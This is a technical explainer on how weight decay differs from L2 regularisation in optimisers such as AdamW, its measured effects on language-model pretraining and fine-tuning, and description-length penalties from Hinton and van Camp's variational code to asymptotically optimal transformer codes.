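Large language models rarely have an L2 term in their loss. They usually have weight decay, and the two are the same only for the simplest optimiser. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η, a loss gradient g and an L2 penalty makes the update

w − η(g + 2λw) = (1 − 2ηλ)w − ηg

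so each step shrinks the weight by a fixed fraction and then follows the loss.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's average gradient by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients usually are. If the loss includes an L2 penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too. If two weights are equal in size but one has typical gradients of 10 and the other 0.1, the penalty shrinks the first 100 times more slowly, for a reason unrelated to complexity.

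AdamW, which Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter introduced, keeps the decay outside the division. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, write it as two updates:

θ′ = θ − η × m / (√v + ε)

new θ = θ′ − ηλθ

Here θ is a weight, m is a running average of its gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every weight now shrinks by the same fraction, ηλ, at each step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, this is 0.01%, so a weight with no gradient would fall to 37% of its value in 10,000 steps. The ratio m/√v is rarely much above 1, so a weight tends to stay below about 1/λ in size. That limit is 10 for λ = 0.1 and about 0.3 for λ = 3.2.

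Strictly speaking, AdamW's weight decay is not a complexity penalty, because it adds nothing to the loss. A weight θ stops changing when m = −λ√v × θ (ignoring ε), where m and v are running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. An L2 penalty would give the same result only if each weight had its own coefficient, larger for weights with larger gradients. The λ in AdamW therefore does not correspond to any prior chosen before seeing the data.

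Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, report that some language-model training still uses the L2 form of weight decay. They found that this form was ineffective in a popular version of Signum, an optimiser that uses only the sign of each averaged gradient. A small L2 term seldom changes that sign, so they wrote a version with decoupled decay.

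### Rescaling a ReLU unit

The L2 penalty depends on the weights, but many different sets of weights produce the same function. A ReLU unit, the most common building block of neural networks, passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. With incoming weights w and a single outgoing weight a, it contributes

a × max(0, w·x)

to the next layer. For any positive c, multiplying w by c and dividing a by c leaves this contribution unchanged for every input x. The L2 penalty does change, from |w|² + a² to c²|w|² + a²/c², where |w| is the length of the vector w. The cheapest choice is c² = |a|/|w|, which makes the two terms equal and their sum 2|a||w|. For instance, a unit with |w| = 4 and a = 1 has a penalty of 17, and the same unit rescaled to |w| = 2 and a = 2 has a penalty of 8.

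The general result, which *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) calls the neural balance theorem, is that the incoming and outgoing weight vectors of every such unit have equal length at a minimum of the penalised loss. The product |a||w| measures how strongly the unit affects the output. At such a minimum, L2 adds up these products without squaring them, so it acts as an L1 penalty on whole units. In a linear model, L2 shrinks weights without making them zero, but here it can switch off entire units. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) calls this the "secret sparsity of weight decay".

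The theorem describes the minimum, which training may not reach. *PathProx* (2022) reports that gradient descent with weight decay rarely produces such sparse solutions, and proposes an algorithm that works directly on the products of the weights.

Greater depth makes the effect stronger. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) considers many small networks side by side, each with L layers, whose outputs add up. If s is the product of the sizes of a small network's layers, the cheapest way to spread s over the layers has a squared-weight total of

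L × s^(2/L)

With two layers, the penalty is 32 for either one small network of strength 16 or sixteen of strength 1 each. With four layers, it is 16 for the single strong network and 64 for the sixteen weak ones. As the number of layers L grows, the penalty depends more on how many small networks are active and less on how strong they are, which brings it closer to an L0 penalty.

By the same formula, doubling the strength s doubles the penalty in a two-layer network but raises it by only 15% in a ten-layer one. *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks via Weight Scale Shifting Invariant* (2020) argues that weight decay is ineffective in deep networks because training can lower the penalty by moving scale between layers without changing the function. Training can do this only until the layers are balanced, so the slow growth of the balanced penalty with s is the more lasting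 problem.

A related effect occurs in the attention layers of language models, which determine how much each word draws on the others. An attention layer multiplies a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix. Han and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Kobayashi and colleagues that an L2 penalty on these two matrices amounts to an L1-type penalty on the singular values of their product. Each singular value measures how much a matrix stretches one direction, and the matrix's rank is the number of non-zero singular values. The penalty should therefore lower the rank by pushing some of these values to zero.

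Han and colleagues tested this on billion-parameter language models trained with AdamW. At the usual decay of 0.1, the product had nearly full rank, while a decay of 1.0 cut the rank roughly in half. The value and projection matrices in the same layers stayed close to full rank even at 1.0. The hidden preference for sparse solutions therefore exists in these models but has little effect at the usual decay.

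### Weights followed by normalisation

Rescaling has a more drastic effect in networks with normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean of a unit's outputs over a batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the unit's incoming weights doubles both its outputs and their standard deviation, so the result is unchanged. *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) calls such weights scale-invariant. Shrinking them can bring their L2 penalty arbitrarily close to zero without changing the function, so the penalty gives no information about the function's complexity.

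Weight decay still affects how these weights train. Multiplying them by c divides their gradient by c, so larger weights receive smaller gradients. Only their direction matters, and the change in direction per step is roughly proportional to η/|w|², which researchers call the effective learning rate. The loss gradient is also always at right angles to the weights, because moving along their own direction changes nothing. By Pythagoras' theorem, every step then lengthens them:

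new |w|² = |w|² + η²|g|²

Without decay, the weights keep growing and training slows down. Decay by a fraction ηλ per step removes about 2ηλ|w|² from the squared length. The two effects cancel when

η|g| / |w| = √(2ηλ)

The left-hand side is the angle, in radians, by which the weights turn at each step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the angle is 0.01, or about 0.6 degrees. In this balance, doubling the decay has the same effect on the angle as doubling the learning rate.

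Experiments in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) support this account. Without weight decay, the effective learning rate of a network with batch normalisation fell by a factor of ten over the first 50 epochs (passes through the data), while with decay it stayed roughly constant within each stage of the learning-rate schedule. This difference explained nearly all of the improvement in accuracy on new data that came from decay, probably because larger steps add more random noise to training, which discourages overfitting.

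*Norm matters* (2018) tested the explanation directly. It recorded the sizes of the weights in a run with decay, then trained without decay while adjusting the learning rate to reproduce the same effective steps. Accuracy was similar throughout training. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) cites a related result by Li and Arora that an exponentially growing learning rate can replace weight decay for scale-invariant weights.

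The account does not cover every layer, because the final layer of a classifier usually has no normalisation after it, as *FixNorm* (2021) points out. *FixNorm* also notes that the correction in *Norm matters* requires measurements from a run with decay. In *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), decay settings between 0.01 and 0.1 shrank two normalised layers far more than the network's output layer. Much of the fall in the total L2 penalty can therefore come from layers where the size of the weights does not affect what the network computes.

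Llama-type language models fall between these cases. They normalise the input to each block of layers rather than the output of each matrix, so shrinking a single matrix usually changes the function. The effect of weight decay on these models is largely an empirical question.

### Language models trained on fresh data

Weight decay is usually set to 0.1 in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Its benefit is uncertain when every token (a word or piece of a word) is new. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an autoregressive model, which predicts each token from the ones before it, and a diffusion model, which learns to fill in randomly masked tokens. Each had a billion parameters and was trained with and without decay. In a single pass over 96 billion tokens, neither benefited from decay,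 and both learned faster without it.

Semenov and colleagues found the opposite. They trained models with 124 million parameters on up to 16.8 billion fresh tokens. The final loss was much worse with no weight decay than with a decay of 0.1, and for most optimisers the gap widened as training went on. For AdamW, a decay of 0.5 was better than 0.1 in all but the longest run. Both teams used about 100 tokens or more per parameter in their longest runs, so the amount of data relative to model size does not explain the disagreement. The models differed in size, and the learning rates may have differed too. With AdamW, the learning rate also affects the strength of the decay.

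Another reason to keep some decay is to limit rounding errors. In Ni and colleagues' runs, the weights always grew larger without it. Their training format, bf16, stores only seven binary digits of a number's fractional part, so above 128 it can represent only whole numbers. They warn that such coarse rounding can badly damage a model.

### Language models trained on repeated data

The results are clearer when training text is limited. Ni and colleagues repeated their comparison with 1 billion unique tokens and 96 epochs, so the models again processed 96 billion tokens. This time the autoregressive model did far worse without weight decay, in loss on new text and on benchmarks. The diffusion model was much less sensitive, although weight decay still improved its final results. Random masking hides different tokens each time a sentence is repeated, which probably helps keep the diffusion model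 from memorising the text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how to make the best use of 200 million tokens of web text when computing power is no constraint. They trained Llama-style models of four sizes with AdamW. With the usual decay of 0.1, the largest model, at 1.4 billion parameters, did worse than the one with 600 million, even after they had tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each size. They then tuned the decay as well. The best values were 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. The loss now fell steadily with size, following

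loss ≈ 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 3.78 for the smallest model and 3.47 for the largest. The value of 3.43 for an infinitely large model is an extrapolation from four sizes, though it varied by at most 0.02 across three random seeds.

The best weight decay also depended on whether the models were used alone or in an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Ensembling also reduces overfitting. For ensembles of 300-million-parameter models, the loss extrapolated to infinitely many members was 3.34 with the settings that suited a single model. It dropped to 3.27 when each member had less decay and trained for more epochs, even though each member then overfitted more.

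Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the trade-off across hundreds of models, from 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They used between 50 million and 6 billion unique tokens and up to 16 epochs, and kept the other training settings the same when they changed the decay. Their simplest formula for the loss is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

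where N is the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens and R the number of extra passes. E is a floor that no amount of data or parameters can lower. The next two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. The last term is the cost of overfitting, which rises with every repetition and is worse for large models on small datasets. They fitted the formula separately for each level of decay:

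| Decay λ | Loss floor E | Overfitting coefficient P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.0231 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 0.0129 |
| 1.0 | 2.05 | 0.0071 |
| 3.0 | 2.79 | 0.0008 |

Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the overfitting coefficient by about 70% but raises the loss floor. For a model with 250 million parameters trained once on 6 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 2.82 with the weaker decay and 2.97 with the stronger. If the same model is instead trained on 100 million tokens eight times, it predicts 3.68 with the weaker decay and 3.45 with the stronger.

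Lovelace and colleagues tested a fuller version of the formula on new runs, using the model size and number of epochs it gave for each level of weight decay. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better. With 250 million unique tokens, doubling the compute from 5 × 10^18 to 10^19 operations raised perplexity from 22.9 to 23.1 at a decay of 0.1, but lowered it from 21.7 to 20.3 at a decay of 1.0. With 500 million unique tokens and 10^19 operations, perplexity was slightly lower with the weaker decay, at 18.5 against 18.8. With three times the compute, it was lower with the stronger decay, at 16.6 against 18.2.

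Decay values from different studies are not directly comparable, because AdamW shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay. Lovelace and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0002, so their "strong" decay of 1.0 removed at most 0.02% of a weight per step. The best 600-million-parameter model of Kim and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 3.2, which removed at most 0.32%, or 16 times as much. The number of tokens in each step also affects the comparison.

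Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tuned the decay and learning rate together for models with 30 million and 370 million parameters. They too found that models needed more decay when the data was repeated more. With many passes over the data, the best decay for the smaller model reached 1.6, the highest value they tried, so the true optimum may be higher. They found the effect to be strongest in small models, whereas Kim and colleagues found that large models needed the most decay. This may be because Kim and colleagues gave every model the same 200 million tokens, so their larger models had less data per parameter, while Qin and colleagues compared settings at fixed ratios of tokens to parameters.

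The repeated-data experiments are good evidence that decay reduces overfitting, but they don't show that it does so by making the learned function simpler. Stronger decay also makes the weights smaller, so the same learning rate changes them by a larger proportion, which could also reduce overfitting. Training without decay but with the same effective step sizes as a run with decay, as in *Norm matters*, would help separate the two explanations.

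### The best decay for later fine-tuning

Developers usually choose the decay that gives the lowest loss after pretraining. Han and colleagues tested whether the same value is best for a model that will then be fine-tuned, or trained further on a particular task. They pretrained five groups of models, varying the decay within each group and the architecture, size or amount of data between groups. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks. The last column below gives the decay with the best average result on six reasoning tasks.

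| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the pretraining decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. In the last group, raising the decay from 0.1 to 0.3 worsened the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621, and raising it to 1.0 worsened it to 2.706. But the models trained with these two higher decays both did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the model with the lowest pretraining loss. Higher pretraining decay still helped when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate in both phases, and the batch size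 and decay during fine-tuning.

Han and colleagues suggest several explanations. Models with more decay had attention matrices of lower rank, and a linear classifier could more easily identify a text's topic or sentiment from the models' internal representations. These models also had a smaller gap between training and validation loss. Han and colleagues don't show that any of these differences is the cause, and the smaller gap alone is weak evidence of better learning, since a model can narrow it by fitting its training data less well. They also caution that for very large models trained on far more data, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than easier fine-tuning.

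The decay applied during fine-tuning seems to matter less. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) varied it and found only a small and noisy effect on the loss. It cites Kim and colleagues, who similarly found that, when data was scarce, decay helped pretraining but not continued training of an existing model.

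## Putting a model's description length into the training loss

Several penalties count the bits needed to transmit a trained network, unlike penalties on the size or number of weights. Each one fixes a code for networks and adds the code length to the training loss, which already measures the bits needed to encode the data. Whether gradient descent can minimise the total depends largely on what the code describes and how precisely.

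### Weights as fractions

*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) uses a two-part code that describes a whole network, including its wiring. The networks are recurrent, meaning they read a sequence one symbol at a time and can carry information from each step to the next. The code starts with the number of units. For each unit, it then gives the activation function (which turns the unit's input into its output), the bias if there is one, and the outgoing connections. Each connection is encoded as a target unit, a weight, and one bit for whether the signal arrives immediately or at the next time step.

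Each weight is a fraction with a sign. The sign takes one bit, and the numerator and denominator use a prefix code for whole numbers:

code for n = ⌈log2 n⌉ ones, then a zero, then n in binary

The leading ones give the number's length in binary digits. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so it becomes 1110101. The table compares the resulting code lengths with the squares that an L2 penalty would add up.

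| Weight | As a fraction | Bits | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 100/1 | 18 | 10,000 |
| 0.333… | 1/3 | 8 | 0.111 |
| 0.333 | 333/1,000 | 41 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 12 | 0.01 |
| 0.02234 | 1117/50,000 | 57 | 0.0005 |

The weight 100 takes less than a third as many bits as 0.02234, although its square is 20 million times larger. Every digit adds to the description length, so a network can no longer store a lot of information in the digits of a small weight without increasing the penalty.

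Some of the code lengths are design choices. A linear activation function adds 0 bits, squaring adds 2, a ReLU or sigmoid adds 4, and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 adds 8. A prefix code with several options can't assign 0 bits to one of them, but an extra bit per unit would fix this. These numbers depend on a judgement about which functions are simple, and a different judgement would change which network has the shortest description.

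The code also fails to exploit some regularities, so a thousand identical weights take a thousand times as many bits to describe as one. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) avoids this with a code that writes a network as a string of symbols and can abbreviate repeated stretches. A very large network can therefore have a short description if its weights follow a pattern. If a network carries out a short program, its description length is at most a constant times L³V² times a logarithmic factor, where L is the program's length and V is its number of variables.

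Gradient descent can't minimise the length of the fraction code. Moving a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001, or 1,001/10,000, lengthens its code from 12 to 51 bits, and moving it a little further may shorten it again. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) plots the penalties around a hand-built network. The L1 and L2 surfaces are smooth, but the fraction code's is jagged and gives an optimiser no slope to follow, as Abudy and colleagues also note.

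Lan and colleagues therefore search with a genetic algorithm. It draws two networks at random from a population, compares their total description lengths, and replaces the longer one with a slightly altered copy of the shorter. An alteration may add or remove a unit or connection, switch an activation function, or change the numerator or denominator of a weight. They ran 250 populations of 500 networks each for 25,000 generations, with occasional exchanges between populations. That comes to about 3 billion candidates per run for networks with a handful of units, so the method would be impractical for a network with millions of weights.

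One compromise is to penalise a rough, differentiable estimate of the description length. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, train networks in which every connection applies its own learned function of one variable. Each function is a sum of terms from a dictionary, such as sin(x) or 1/x, and each term has a random gate of the kind Louizos and colleagues devised for the L0 penalty. At its standard setting, and before any weighting by type of term, the loss adds ½ log n for each term expected to stay open, where n is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples this is about 5 bits per term, the same as for the bias of the coin. The penalty does not depend on a coefficient's digits, and the loss does not count the bits needed to state which terms are open. Bagrow and Bongard say that it is not a complete description-length code, and they leave the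 strength of the penalty adjustable.

### A price for precision

In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp start from the observation that ordinary weight decay is already a crude description-length method. Its bell-shaped prior gives a code length for the weights if they are all rounded to the same fine grid. They call this "a terrible waste of bits", because many weights could be far less exact without much effect on the network's predictions.

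Their variational code describes a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Training adjusts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which says how much random noise the weight can bear. The cost function is

KL(Q‖P) + expected cost of the data when the weights come from Q

where P is the prior and Q the distribution after training. If P is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the KL divergence for one weight, in bits, is

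−log2 σ + (σ² + μ² − 1) / (2 ln 2)

For μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, this gives 2.8 bits, as in the PAC-Bayes example. The length falls to 0.2 bits if σ is 1 and rises to 9.4 bits if σ is 0.001. Below σ = 0.1, each tenfold gain in precision adds about 3.3 bits. A weight whose distribution equals the prior takes zero bits.

Noise makes the data more expensive, and this limits how far σ can grow. Suppose that noise of variance σ² raises the expected data cost by ½hσ² (using natural logarithms), where h measures how sharply the loss curves around the weight's best value. The total is then lowest at

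σ² = 1 / (1 + h)

If the loss doesn't depend on the weight, h is 0, σ returns to 1 and μ to 0, and the weight takes no bits to describe. With h = 99, the best σ is 0.1. The data term of the loss is a sum over examples, so h grows in proportion to their number n. The best σ therefore shrinks like 1/√n, and the weight's description length rises by ½ log2 n bits, as it did for the coin.

### Bits back

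The bits-back argument explains how a weight can be sent for 2.8 bits, and why a noisy weight doesn't need more bits than an exact one even though the receiver has to learn both its mean and its spread. According to *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004), Chris Wallace introduced the scheme in 1990, and Hinton and van Camp named it.

The sender and the receiver agree in advance on the network's architecture, the prior, the training procedure and its starting point. Both have the inputs, and only the sender has the labels. For a weight with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, on a grid with steps of 2^(−20), the exchange goes like this:

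1. The sender trains the network and obtains the distribution Q.
2. The sender picks one exact grid value from Q. The choice needs a source of random bits, and the sender can use another message that has to go out anyway. On average the choice uses up 18.7 bits of that message.
3. The sender transmits the exact value with a code based on the prior. This takes 21.5 bits on average.
4. The sender transmits the labels, encoded with the predictions of the network that has these exact weights.
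5. The receiver decodes the weights and then the labels, and now has the full training set. By running the same training procedure, the receiver obtains the same Q.
6. Knowing both Q and the value that the sender picked from it, the receiver works out which random bits led to that choice, and so reads the 18.7 bits of the other message.

Sending the weight therefore took a net 21.5 − 18.7 = 2.8 bits. A grid 1,000 times finer would add about 10 bits to both the number sent and the number recovered, so the step size doesn't affect the net total. If Q held a single exact value, no bits would be recovered, and the total would rise without limit as the grid became finer. *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (2017) makes the same point by noting that the entropy of an infinitely precise weight is minus infinity.

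Honkela and Valpola also show which Q gives the shortest code. Up to the fixed precision of the data, the expected length equals

−log2 P(D | M) + KL(Q‖exact posterior)

The first part is the code length that corresponds to MacKay's evidence, and no choice of Q can make the code shorter than this. The best Q is the exact Bayesian posterior, and any simpler distribution lengthens the code by its distance from that posterior. Hinton and van Camp used distributions that treat the noise in each weight as independent, which is rarely true of the exact posterior, so their code is longer than it could be. The two expected this extra length to push training towards solutions in which the noise is close to independent.

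The KL term is a smooth function of μ and σ, so gradient descent can use it. The expected description length of the data given the weights is harder to compute. Hinton and van Camp could calculate it exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs, and they needed large tables to do so. Later methods estimate it by sampling. They draw a random number ε from a standard normal distribution, set the weight to μ + σε, and run the network. The loss then varies smoothly with μ and σ. In 2011, Alex Graves's *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* showed that a stochastic method could be applied to most networks.

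### A minimum that predicts nothing

Hinton and van Camp tested their code on a task with very little data. The network had to predict how effective a peptide molecule was from 128 numbers that described it. It had 521 weights and biases and only 105 training molecules. They report errors relative to the error from always guessing the average:

| Method | Error on 420 new molecules |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.967 |
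| Weight decay, tuned | 0.317 |
| Variational code | 0.286 |

The improvement over weight decay is small, and a linear model with a penalty chosen to suit the test data reached 0.291. Hinton and van Camp call the results preliminary.

A more serious problem is that the good network did not have the shortest description. When they applied the full penalty from the start, training quickly settled on a network whose weights were all equal and negative and which always predicted the average. They avoided this by multiplying the penalty by 0.05 at first and raising the factor to 1 in stages, but the useless network still had a lower total description length than any other solution they found. They describe this as "a serious embarrassment" for the MDL principle or for their way of describing the weights.

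Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Under their code, reducing the relative error on the 105 training molecules from 1 to 0.286 would save

(105 / 2) × log2(1 / 0.286) ≈ 95 bits

With that training error, the useful network would have the shorter total description only if its 521 weights took less than 95 bits more to encode than those of the useless one, or about 0.18 bits more per weight. A better fit to the training data would raise this limit only slightly. With so few examples, describing even a real regularity may take more bits than it saves. The staged penalty worked because it led training to a local minimum, where it stayed.

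Blier and Ollivier found a similar pattern much later with more data. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks with the shortest variational codes were small, and they classified new images less accurately than networks trained in the usual way. Part of the fault may lie with the code, since independent bell curves are a poor description of what a network's weights have in common. (A prequential code avoids describing weights at all, though Yang and colleagues prove that its excess over the trained network's own loss still bounds the description length of the parameters.)

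The variational code length also differs from the size of a stored file. A receiver can recover the bits subtracted by the bits-back argument only by decoding all the training labels and repeating the training, which is pointless for someone who just wants to run the network. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017) says that bits-back is often impractical in real-world settings and suggests rounding each weight to a limited number of bits instead. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) adds that the well-known method in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* is motivated by bits-back but doesn't aim for the code length that bits-back allows in theory.

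### Learning how many bits each weight gets

If the aim is a small file, training can adjust the number of bits in it directly. *Self-Compressing Neural Networks* (Cséfalvay, 2023) adds the network's size to the loss and learns the format of the weights. As Imagination Technologies' *Self-compressing neural networks* explains, the software divides a weight by a step size, limits the result to the range that b bits can represent, rounds it to a whole number, and multiplies by the step size again. With a step size of 0.25 and b = 3, the range is −4 to 3, so a weight of 0.6 becomes 2.4, then 2, and finally 0.5. With b = 2, the range is only −2 to 1, and the same weight becomes 0.25.

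*Optimizing Deep Neural Networks using Safety-Guided Self Compression* (2025) uses the same kind of rounding, with a separate bit count b for each output channel, the group of weights that produces one of a layer's outputs. The penalty is a coefficient times the average number of bits. A channel that falls to zero bits carries no information, so engineers can delete it.

Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary gradients would never change b or the weights. Most of these methods use a trick called the straight-through estimator: the network computes its output with rounded weights, but the gradient calculation pretends that the rounding didn't happen. The bit count itself can be a smooth formula. In *Automatic Joint Structured Pruning and Quantization for Efficient Neural Network Training* (2025), it is

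b = log2(q^t / d + 1) + 1

where q is the largest weight the format can represent, t bends the scale, and d is the step size. For q = 1, t = 1 and d = 1/7, the formula gives 4 bits, enough for the 15 whole numbers from −7 to 7. Training can vary q, t and d continuously, and engineers round b at the end.

Défossez, Adi and Synnaeve (2021), in *Differentiable Model Compression via Pseudo Quantization Noise*, replace the straight-through estimator with random noise, added during training, that is about as large as the rounding error would be. Removing one bit roughly doubles the noise. Because the size of the noise varies smoothly with the number of bits, an ordinary gradient measures how much a slight reduction in precision would raise the loss. *Not All Bits Have Equal Value* likewise trains a noise level for each weight and derives the weight's precision from it. This is close to Hinton and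 van Camp's idea that a weight which tolerates noise should need few bits, but here the saving makes the model file itself smaller.

A description-length penalty can make networks much smaller. Défossez and colleagues made a 12-layer image-recognition transformer more than eight times smaller, using fewer than 4 bits per weight on average, and lost 0.3% in accuracy. Cséfalvay matched the accuracy of the uncompressed network with as little as 3% of the bits and 18% of the weights. If the original used 32-bit numbers, that leaves about 5 bits for each remaining weight. Neither result is evidence that the smaller network learned a simpler rule or predicts better than the original.

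This kind of bit count is still a crude measure of description length. It assigns the same number of bits to every value in a channel, so a channel of 1,000 identical weights gets the same total as one of 1,000 unrelated weights at the same precision.

### Pulling weights towards shared values

A mixture prior is a weighted sum of several bell curves whose centres, widths and proportions adapt during training. It gives common weight values short codes, because a weight near the centre of a narrow curve has high prior probability. The gradient of the penalty pulls such a weight closer to that centre, much as L2 pulls weights towards zero, and the centres move towards the weights around them. With narrow curves at 0 and 1, a weight of 0.2 moves towards 0 and a weight of 0.9 towards 1, unless the data loss has a stronger gradient in another direction. Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced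 this form of soft weight-sharing in 1992, and *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* applies it to compressing larger networks.

Shaw and colleagues calculate the description length of weights that have settled on a few exact values. The best prior then has an extremely narrow peak at each value, whose height matches how often that value occurs. Sending N weights takes N × H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of these frequencies. Suppose 900 of 1,000 weights are 0, 50 are 1 and 50 are −1. The entropy is 0.57 bits per weight, so the weights take about 570 bits, plus a few to describe the prior.

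They also show why a prior with a single bell curve can require more bits than necessary. Suppose a sender uses the sign of one weight to convey a yes or a no. Under a prior with one peak at zero, a distribution that is clearly positive or clearly negative has to be narrow or far from zero, and either takes extra bits. By the formula for the KL divergence, getting the sign right 99% of the time takes at least 1.3 bits, and 99.99% takes at least 1.9. With a prior that has narrow peaks at −1 and 1, the sender can convey the answer almost without error using 1 bit.

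The mixture prior causes a technical difficulty, because the KL divergence between a bell curve and a mixture has no simple formula. Hinton and van Camp replaced it with an upper bound:

−ln Σ π_i × e^(−G_i)

Here π_i is the proportion of curve i in the mixture and G_i is the divergence from that curve alone. The bound is the length of a real code in which the sender picks one of the curves at random, announces the choice, and uses that curve to encode the weight. The receiver later recovers the random bits used to choose the curve and the weight. In the peptide experiment, the prior was a mixture of five curves, and the trained weights formed three fairly sharp clusters.

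Hinton and van Camp did not count the bits needed to send the fitted prior. This matters little for a prior made of five curves, but in general those bits have to be counted. Otherwise a prior could have a separate peak for every weight, and the weights would need no bits of their own because the description of the prior would contain all their information.

### Codes that approach Kolmogorov complexity

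Each of these codes captures only some regularities. A fraction code can't exploit repetition, and a mixture prior can exploit repeated values but not a pattern in their order. Kolmogorov complexity would capture every regularity, but no program can compute it. Shaw and colleagues ask whether a code for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can come arbitrarily close to that ideal as the transformers grow.

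They call such a family of codes asymptotically optimal. The definition uses Kolmogorov complexity with limited resources. Let K_R(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes the function f within a limit R on running time and memory. A family with one code for each R is asymptotically optimal if a single constant c exists such that, for every dataset and every R,

shortest total under the code for R ≤ min over f of [K_R(f) − log2 P(labels | inputs, f)] + c

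Raising the limits cannot increase the minimum on the right, because every program that fits within small limits also fits within larger ones. As the limits grow, the minimum falls to within a constant of the best total that any two-part code could achieve.

The proof that such a family exists builds a transformer that imitates a Turing machine. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer: it reads and writes symbols on tapes, one cell at a time, and follows a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine takes its program from one of the tapes and can carry out any computation. The construction has these parts:

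- **Tape.** Each position in the transformer's input stands for one cell of a tape. Extra positions placed in front of the real input hold the program and provide working memory.
- **Steps.** One layer performs one step of the machine. Attention fetches the symbol under the machine's reading head and lets the head move to a neighbouring cell, and the rest of the layer applies the table of rules. All layers have the same weights, so allowing more steps requires more layers but no further weights to describe.
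- **Program.** Each bit of the program is a single trainable number, 1 or −1, at one of the extra positions. The other weights act as an interpreter and are the same for every program.

Shaw and colleagues used ALTA, a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights, to write a procedure that produces the weights for any program z. The prior gives these weights a probability of 2^(−|z|), where |z| is the length of z in bits, so their description length is exactly |z|. The shortest description of a function therefore comes from its shortest program within the limits, which proves the first theorem.

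No one could train with this prior, because it gives zero probability to all weights that the procedure doesn't produce. The second theorem therefore replaces it with a variational code and mixture priors that training can adjust. All the numbers that can hold program bits have the same prior, with narrow peaks at −1 and 1, so each bit of the program adds 1 bit to the code length, as in the example of the yes-or-no message. Cells beyond the end of the program never affect the output, so their distribution can stay equal to the prior and they add nothing to the code length. The interpreter and the description of the priors add a constant, so the total is again |z| plus a constant, but the objective is now differentiable.

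Shaw and colleagues also examine what happens without these ingredients, using a two-part code that encodes the program's length separately. With room for R_s program bits, the description takes about |z| + log2 R_s bits. For a 1,000-bit program and room for a million bits, this is 1,020 bits plus a constant. With a single bell curve as the prior, which is what weight decay implies, each program bit adds more than 1 bit to the description. If the code has to describe the unused cells too, the description length grows with R_s, even for a short program. If each layer has its own weights, it also grows with the number of layers. Ordinary language models don't share weights across layers, so the second theorem's construction does not apply to them as they stand.

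### What the theorems leave open

The constant c does not depend on the data, but it can be large compared with a particular dataset. If it were 10,000 bits, the guarantee would be useless for labels that take only 5,000 bits to send without a model. The constant also depends on the choice of Turing machine, just as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of language, so two asymptotically optimal codes can still prefer different models.

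For a transformer of fixed size, the guarantee covers only programs that finish within its limits. These limits are tight because the construction uses one layer per step plus two for the output. A Turing machine needs at least 1,000 steps to read 1,000 symbols, so even a very short program that reads that much input requires more than 1,000 layers. Real transformers process all positions in parallel and can represent many functions far more efficiently. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the best code length. The true minimum may be much lower, and the transformer that achieves it may have nothing to do with Turing machines.

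The theorems also require only that each function have one set of weights with a short description. Many other sets compute the same function, and the code may give them very long descriptions. Shaw and colleagues point out that this makes such a code unreliable for comparing networks trained with some other objective, because a network could compute a simple function and still receive a long description.

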